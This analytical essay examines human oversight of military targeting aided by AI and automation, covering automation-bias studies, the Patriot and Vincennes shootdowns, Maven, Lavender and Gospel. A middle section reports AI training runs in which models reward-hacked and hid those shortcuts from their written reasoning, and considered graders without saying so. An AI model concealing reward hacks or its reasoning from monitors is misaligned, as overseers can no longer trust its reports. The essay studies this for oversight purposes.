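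Lack of time is another obstacle. In an experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people could look before and after the AI's suggestion appeared. With less time for the final decision, people stayed closer to the AI's answer, while more time beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgment. An officer who approves 40 files an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is little time to form an independent opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion.

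Users are also likely to resist the more demanding designs. The people in Buçinca's study preferred and trusted the simple explanations more, although the demanding designs protected them better. An army that chose software by asking operators which version they liked could easily pick the wrong one. It might instead require analysts to assess a random tenth of files before seeing the software's answer. If a proper assessment takes ten minutes, this would take under 17 hours per 1,000 files. It would not protect the other 900, but it would show how often analysts and software disagree when they work independently.

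### How much of this evidence is military

Six of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed are labelled "defense", but their participants were apparently not serving officers, and only some of these studies tested explanations. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had 160 undergraduates manage simulated uncrewed vehicles with a recommender that showed its workings, and gave them feedback meant to calibrate their trust. The feedback did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. Alami and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated drone command post with alerts, basic explanations and automatic rerouting. Their work suggests that people may over-rely on a system to save mental effort rather than because they trust it too much. If so, a longer explanation could increase over-reliance.

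In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, every cadet answered before seeing any advice, so the results could not show whether answering first helped. The cadets also received no reasons for the adviser's answers.

Maathuis and Cools simulate a proportionality assessment in which the AI gives explanations in the form of confidence bounds and graphs of how different choices would change the outcome. They assume that these explanations have a quality of 0.75 and that better explanations speed up learning. They also cite an experiment on urban search and rescue in which people came to understand a robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

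The best evidence about professionals comes from hospitals. Radiologists resemble image analysts in some ways, since both search pictures for rare and important signs. But a hospital can often establish later whether a patient had a tumour, while an air force may never learn what was in a building. Image analysts may also face adversaries who deliberately disguise targets, a problem radiologists don't have.

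*AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a 2026 review, notes that studies of interaction often consist of a single short session, which cannot show how trust changes over months of use. It also warns that more information does not always improve decisions and can add to mental load or over-reliance. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, argues that most work on explainable AI overlooks the different ways people process an explanation, from quick intuition to slow reasoning. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, also addresses intuition, which matters most for someone like the sailor, who has no time to reason through a decision.

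### Plausible reasons and true reasons

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Someone who reads only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful. A tester can check faithfulness by changing the input. Suppose a model recommends striking a building and cites lorry traffic. The tester removes the lorries from the file, and the recommendation stays the same. She then removes a note that a senior officer suspects the building, and the recommendation disappears, which shows that the explanation was plausible but not faithful.

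Tao's nuclear experiment produced a possible case of this, when GPT-3.5 launched after receiving AI advice and cited only the warning data. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a larger, more recent example. In one training run, the company accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

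Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

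This could mislead an auditor. Suppose, as a rough example, that the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts that appeared in the written reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might have reported an improvement even though the hidden ones had risen from about 11 to 46.

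This small run did not contribute to any production model and had nothing to do with targeting. But an army could create similar pressure. If a supplier trained a targeting assistant to write reasons that legal advisers approved of, the assistant might produce more acceptable reasons without making better recommendations.

Omissions may also occur without such an accident. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of the Claude Mythos Preview model and found considerations about how a grader would check its work, none of which appeared in its written reasoning. This is a commentator's account of one example from a long technical document, so it does not show how common the problem is.

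Written reasoning is still informative. In tests on coding tasks, the OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model caught reward hacking much better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The first model often wrote openly about how it planned to subvert the task. A record that describes misconduct is a good reason to investigate, though a clean record does not show that nothing went wrong. Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

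### Explanations as evidence for investigators

The case for explanations is stronger after a decision than during it. An investigator has time to compare an explanation with other evidence, and she can study hundreds of decisions together. Suppose the coalition saved the list of sources behind each of 300 target labels. After the strike on the flour warehouse, an investigator learns that its label was based on images from March. She searches the other files, finds 40 more targets with images of the same age, and asks the staff to suspend those targets until someone has reviewed them. The analyst who had only the warehouse file could not have seen that pattern. Saved heatmaps could also help investigators find patterns, such as red areas that repeatedly appear over loading docks.

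Investigators can also test an explanation by running the same version of the software on the warehouse file without the March images and seeing whether the label changes. This requires the armed force to have kept the exact input, the software version and its settings. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators would need to run it many times and compare how often each answer appeared. If the supplier had replaced the model since the strike and kept no copy, nobody could do the test.

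The record must cover the operator as well as the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The paper describes weak bias as similar to complacency and plausibly a form of negligence. In the warehouse case, a log could show whether the analyst opened the photograph of the delivery lorry. If she never did, the investigator would ask about her workload and how prominently the screen displayed the photograph. If she had it open for a minute, the investigator would ask why she discounted it. If she had it open for only two seconds, the log would leave unclear whether she had taken it in.

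Investigators also need a record of the reasons the commander saw on the screen when making the decision. If someone asks a language model months later why it recommended a strike, it will write a new explanation rather than retrieve a record of its original computation. The new explanation may be more careful than anything the commander saw, and could make the decision look better or worse than it was.

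Using written reasons for audit also limits how engineers can use them in training. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An armed force that found misconduct in a model's reasoning would want the supplier to train the model to stop. If the supplier did so by penalising the written reasoning, the misconduct could continue while leaving less evidence in the records for later investigators.

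## Air defence accidents before modern AI

Investigators had detailed records of what crews saw and did long before armed forces used machine learning to find targets. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators recovered data tapes that showed the aircraft's path second by second and the buttons operators had pressed. British and American boards later investigated the US Army's Patriot missile batteries after they shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Unlike people in experiments, who know they are not in danger, these crews thought they were about to be attacked.

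### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptors at threats. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the system for the Army, wrote in 2017 for the Washington think tank CNAS that Patriot was among the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, show the crew the results as icons.

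In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

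The computer had applied written criteria for speed, path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the aircraft's return procedures had not allowed for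 the position of the Patriots. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

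Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds. The board's figure may measure a different interval, and it is probably the better guide to the whole decision because the board had witness statements from both countries.

### Two wrong targets in eleven

Another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Less is public about what this crew saw. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and the human in the loop confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

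By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired at eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compares those nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition sorties. If a system mistakes one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it classifies 99.995% of sorties correctly. Over 41,000 sorties it will still produce about two false alarms, so with nine real missiles, about two in eleven alarms will be false. A test report might give the 99.995% figure, but a crew looking at a symbol on the screen needs to know how likely the alarm is to be false.

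The computer's accuracy also differed by label. When it showed a ballistic missile and the crew fired, it was right nine times out of ten. Crews fired only once at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. A crew could not judge from the system's success against ballistic missiles whether to trust its anti-radiation missile label, a problem Lee and See describe as a lack of functional specificity.

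According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training as "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

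It is therefore hard to accuse the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado of automation bias. The symbol, the closing track and the lack of a reply all pointed to a missile, and nobody had told the crew how often the symbol was wrong. The Army relied on the system more than its reliability warranted, even though it had the test results. Hawley likewise traces the failure to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

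The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, which had already failed in many exercises, and weak links between air defence systems. It also blamed a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would not have been enough, since an operator who knows only what the icon shows has little reason to override the system. When the Army later tested upgraded Patriot software, Hawley found that training had again fallen short and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent".

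### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes crew erred in a different way, because their system's data contradicted what they believed. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used that airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

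The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other data and displayed them in the command centre. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony. The table gives the main steps, with times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

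| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, IFF Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing orders |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14; another tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer jumps up and says it may be an airliner; the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
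| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Captain Will Rogers turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people aboard died. The plane had climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor from take-off. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

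The report of an F-14 began with a real signal. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the area his separate IFF display checked for replies did not move with the track. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered the ship's query, and unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried its signal to the ship. The reply's code matched one that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

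The supposed descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported it had a read-out that showed the altitude rising. He may have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he may have unconsciously distorted the data because he was convinced the aircraft was an attacking F-14. Three others supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached their conclusion independently. If they shared one error, their agreement added little evidence, as in the two-judges calculation.

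The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own read-out. Rogers had his screen set to show the gunboats, and the large displays could not show altitude. One operator asked the system more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong button.

Two men aboard USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled telling the officer in charge of their command centre, who did not remember hearing it.

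### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The official investigation confirms that the aircraft was ascending, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. Radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. Writers nevertheless often describe the incident as one in which people ignored correct information from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat it as algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues at CSET write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending.

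Aegis displayed the track's number, position, course, speed, altitude and Mode III code, 6760, along with an identity entered by the crew, which was first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The speed and steady climb were consistent with an airliner, but the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft could also reply in Mode III. One automatic rule could mark unidentified tracks as assumed enemies, but only above 1,150 knots, three times the speed of the Airbus.

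Aegis made no recommendation about the aircraft's identity, so the crew had none to reject. They trusted one instrument reading that did not come from the aircraft and overlooked or misread several correct ones. However, Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and argued that even without the F-14 report Rogers would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. If Crowe was right, the most important error may have come from the standing orders, under which every track from Iran received that label. Crist undertook to correct the orders.

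### Similar automation in two services

In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The two systems have similar capabilities. Both let operators identify tracks by hand or leave that to software, and both can fire with a person either in the loop or on the loop.

The US Army and Navy use automation in air defence differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and the Army trained crews to go along with the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a single track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe a bias towards the system in the Army and towards the human in the Navy, and conclude that either approach can fail.

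Their evidence about the Navy also shows that distrusting a machine does not necessarily make a crew slow to shoot. The same manual tells crews that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A sailor could therefore doubt the equipment, follow the manual and still fire on an airliner. The comparison relies mainly on doctrine and past accidents, and the two systems had different missions, so it cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from doctrine.

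After 2003 the Army tried moving Patriot's firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger coordination centre. Hawley describes this centre as similar in concept to the command centre on an Aegis cruiser, where the Vincennes crew made their mistakes. A larger crew can catch more errors only if some of its members look at the data themselves.

Kahn and colleagues, who also draw on Tesla's driver assistance and Airbus and Boeing cockpits, make one recommendation at each of three levels. For users, they want standards that test whether people understand what a system can and cannot do. Such a test would have to include false alarms. A certificate is not enough to show this understanding, since the RAF board described the Patriot crew as fully trained.

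Designers should keep to a consistent approach that allows for human limits, and explain any departure from it to existing users. Fogarty and Crowe made more specific proposals for Aegis, including showing altitude on the large screen and having the IFF display follow the selected track. Organisations should also review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes. Patriot is a good example of why this is needed. Hawley describes how its operators gradually became supervisors of automation over 25 years, while their training stayed much the same.

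### Who faced consequences

No one in the Vincennes crew was punished. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct, and the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline. Crist had censured one person, whose name the Pentagon removed from the published text. The Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

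The United States settled with Iran at the International Court of Justice in 1996 and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, according to Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, describes the payment as *ex gratia*, meaning the government admitted no legal liability.

The Ministry of Defence summary and Hawley's report mention no punishment, decoration or compensation in the Patriot cases. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors and found that the battery had complied with its rules of engagement. That finding may well be fair to the crew, but the people who wrote the classification criteria and left false alarms out of the training are not named.

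### From written rules to learned models

Three shootdowns cannot show how often crews make such mistakes. Investigators studied these three because people died. Boards of inquiry do not examine cases in which a crew waits a few seconds, sees a symbol change and holds fire.

The armed services also investigated themselves. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, so a finding that it worked well suited them. But the tapes also contradicted the Pentagon's initial account. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the airliner was diving outside its corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. This objection applies less to the Tornado inquiry, because the victims' own service was examining another country's crew.

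Both systems used rules that people had written, which made one kind of error easier to find. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria and find them too broad for Iraq, and engineers could then narrow them. A model that has learned to recognise munitions stores from images has no written criteria to examine, so testers have to measure its errors on local buildings. Retraining it to fix one error can introduce others.

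Much of what went wrong did not depend on how the software classified objects. An analyst who sees "probable munitions store" on a map is in much the same position as the Patriot crew with their symbol, particularly if she never received the supplier's test results. A default label can also influence a decision, whether the label came from an admiral's order or a model. The time pressure differs, though. Rogers had only minutes because an aircraft was approaching his ship. A warehouse does not move, so if the officer reviewing it has only 90 seconds, someone on her own side usually set that limit.

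## AI-supported targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and US operations

The public record on the AI systems that armed forces now use to find targets is less detailed than the Vincennes tapes. Outsiders rely on officials' accounts of their successes, companies' product demonstrations, anonymous accounts from soldiers and a few documents not meant for publication. These sources agree fairly well on what the software does, but much less on what people do with its output.

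### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documents.

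The Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition models search the video and images, and the system draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, see which aircraft or weapons are within reach, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks the options. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

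People act at two points in this sequence, when an analyst validates the software's label and when a user selects a target and orders the strike. CSIS calls the validation "quick and straightforward" and says Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It does not cite data on how often analysts reject a label, so its claim about rigour is an opinion.

Accounts differ on what language models contribute to targeting. Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to Maven, and CSIS describes tools for querying documents and building assistants. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Claude also drafts legal justifications for strikes. But Defense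 One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other models and does not itself recommend targets.

This disagreement may be partly about words. If an officer asks for the most important radar sites and Claude assembles a ranked list from other models' detections, one writer could call that a recommendation and another an interface. A tester would still need to know which model ranked the sites. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military work after a dispute over contract terms, and Anthropic has challenged that instruction in court. The results of any tests of Claude's role in Maven would not automatically apply to its replacement.

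### Twenty staff and a thousand targets

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the speed and output of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not show whether the smaller cell would catch as many wrong targets.

Maven's supporters expect the software to give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts had once spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, a target that took 100 staff hours got three hours of analysis. A cell a hundredth of the size with the same output has one staff hour per target, so even if its staff did nothing but analyse, each target would get a third of the earlier analysis time. This calculation is rough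 because Cukor was speaking loosely. Many of the 2,000 staff in the larger cell also probably never analysed targets, in which case analysis time may have risen. But the comparison does not show that the time saved went into more careful checking.

In the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The United States had not made precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

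These figures do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Hundreds of officers can work at once, and staff may have vetted many of the first day's targets months earlier. According to Defense One, Maven identifies possible targets before a conflict as well as during it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI cut the time needed to sift data from hours or days to seconds, but he did not say how long officers took to approve a strike.

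AI can also speed up operations without requiring less checking. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, reports that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery that much sooner is safer, and a false warning usually leads only to a detour.

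Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former senior State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Neither remark comes with data on how officers reviewed targets. The strike count is a popular measure of success because it is available every evening, while the strikes' effect on the war may take months to judge.

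### What the accuracy figures measure

According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, special operations troops at first found early versions of Maven useless and disconnected the software. Its detections were wrong more than half the time, though during one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions but failed after a small change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that its real success rate was about 25%. An analyst who trusted the program's 90% figure would have expected an error rate of 10% rather than about 75%. "It was confidently wrong," the general said, and he blamed the training data.

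Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven recognised objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, so the 84% figure probably comes from one particular test.

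These numbers are too old to describe Maven today. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, but gives no new accuracy figure. Manson's account is the most recent detailed evidence. The accuracy of models trained on desert footage fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and scores fell to between 10% and 30% until suppliers retrained them on local images. A later effort to detect Chinese ships produced a successful demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still unsatisfactory, and spray on a single camera lens can interrupt tracking.

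Poor accuracy in a new region is most dangerous in the opening days of a war, because retraining takes time and strikes may be most frequent then.

Recognising an object is only part of identifying a target. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) retells the account of a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the fatal mistake was judging the vehicle to be a target, and a test of object recognition would not have caught it because the software had correctly detected a vehicle.

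Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose after its introduction. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so outsiders cannot separate the software's effect from changes in where and how American forces were fighting.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel uses the Gospel system to propose buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender to score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) described how the two systems appear to work, using press reports, official statements, a 2023 talk by an Israeli intelligence officer and a book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service.

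Lavender, or a closely related system, apparently uses "positive-unlabelled learning". Engineers give the program data on people the army already believes to be militants and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The program learns what distinguishes the first group and scores everyone else on the same features. Sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones could raise a person's score. Officers then set the score above which someone may become a target. A lower threshold yields more names and, if the scores have any predictive value, a larger share of mistakes.

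+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90% to be correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

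That check would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone, an error that B. described as common. Even if the 90% figure held for the whole list, 3,700 people would be on it wrongly. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold, where the earlier sample no longer applied. Another source said the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so it was also unclear what counted as a correct answer.

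The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The IDF knows its own systems and orders better than any journalist, but it has an obvious interest in how it describes them. Its statement about checking targets and the officers' testimony could both be true, because analysts may not have done what the directives required. The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. According to +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre told an audience in 2023 about a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding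 that people make the final decisions.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), reported much longer reviews. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and on documents it obtained. According to the version that the NZ Herald reprinted, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

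Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the reports of officers reviewing targets in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But Dwoskin's article never calls the earlier claim wrong, and one of its sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the check B. described. Officers most likely spent seconds on some names and hours on others, but nobody has published the proportions.

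The two explanations are also compatible. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate for junior militants has decided that closer checks are not worth the time, and a 20-second review results from that decision. Dwoskin's sources described the same choice about evidence, saying that before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts had to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Commanders reduced this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. One person defended the reduction to one piece as reasonable in wartime but said of what followed, "they sometimes cut all the work".

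Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets there, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The target centre had about 300 soldiers. Checking each of 37,000 names for five hours would take 185,000 hours, or 51 days if all 300 soldiers did nothing else for 12 hours a day. At 20 seconds a name, they could finish in under an hour.

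Senior commanders could not easily compensate by being more sceptical of AI, because the reports they received did not show which findings came from software. To estimate civilian presence in one group of about 50 buildings, a program compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the usual population, and showed a green light if occupancy seemed to be 25% or less. A soldier objected that this missed children and anyone whose phone was off. Human Rights Watch separately found data that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

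The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and that an officer must approve every recommendation. It published no figures that would let outsiders test these claims. The anonymous insiders' accounts also have limits, because each insider knew only his own work, some may have wanted to shift blame to a machine or a superior, and the two investigations may share sources. Their agreement that checks were reduced is still the strongest public evidence of how review worked in practice, partly because several of them defended the policy they described.

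### Ukraine and the last decision

Ukraine's best-known decision support systems are Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva. Kahn and colleagues describe them as tools that combine data from battlefield sensors, make it searchable and offer recommendations. An artillery officer might use such a system to find nearby enemy vehicles that drones have reported and see which guns can reach them. Most public information about the systems covers these functions, and Kahn and colleagues give no figures on how often users follow a wrong recommendation.

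Livingstone interviewed some of the Ukrainian companies that build semi-autonomous drones, and all of them leave the final strike decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, said this is because automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, as the rest are camouflaged, and because an operator can prevent a strike from hitting civilians.

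Matviyuk sells these drones, which makes his admission that automatic targeting misses most targets more credible. He does not regard the human decision as permanent. His company is working to reduce the operator's role, and he thinks autonomous targeting suits large offensives in which the enemy is in the open. Better recognition would remove his first reason for keeping a human decision but not his second, since a drone that recognises every lorry may still be unable to identify who is driving it.

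A drone operator watching live video also has an advantage over a staff officer working from a file. She can see the target as it is now, and because she can watch only one target at a time, extra proposals from the software do not automatically reduce the time she spends on each. The advantage would shrink if she had to supervise ten drones.

### When proposals outnumber reviewers

If software doubles the number of proposed targets and the staff stays the same, reviewers must spend half as long on each, leave some unreviewed or let a queue build up. In wartime a queue looks like a failure, and officers are pressured to clear it. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. The quickest way to comply is to drop the checks that take longest, such as finding a second source, but these are often the only checks that don't depend on the same data as the software.

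Israel is the best-documented case of this mechanism. The evidence for the United States is more indirect. Defense One uses the strike on a school in Minab to argue that Maven proposes targets faster than people can validate them. Livingstone cites a Politico report that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection centre by about 90% and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Such teams help a military identify which of its targets were wrong. The Ukrainian companies have so far kept a person at the stage where more proposals would do the most damage.

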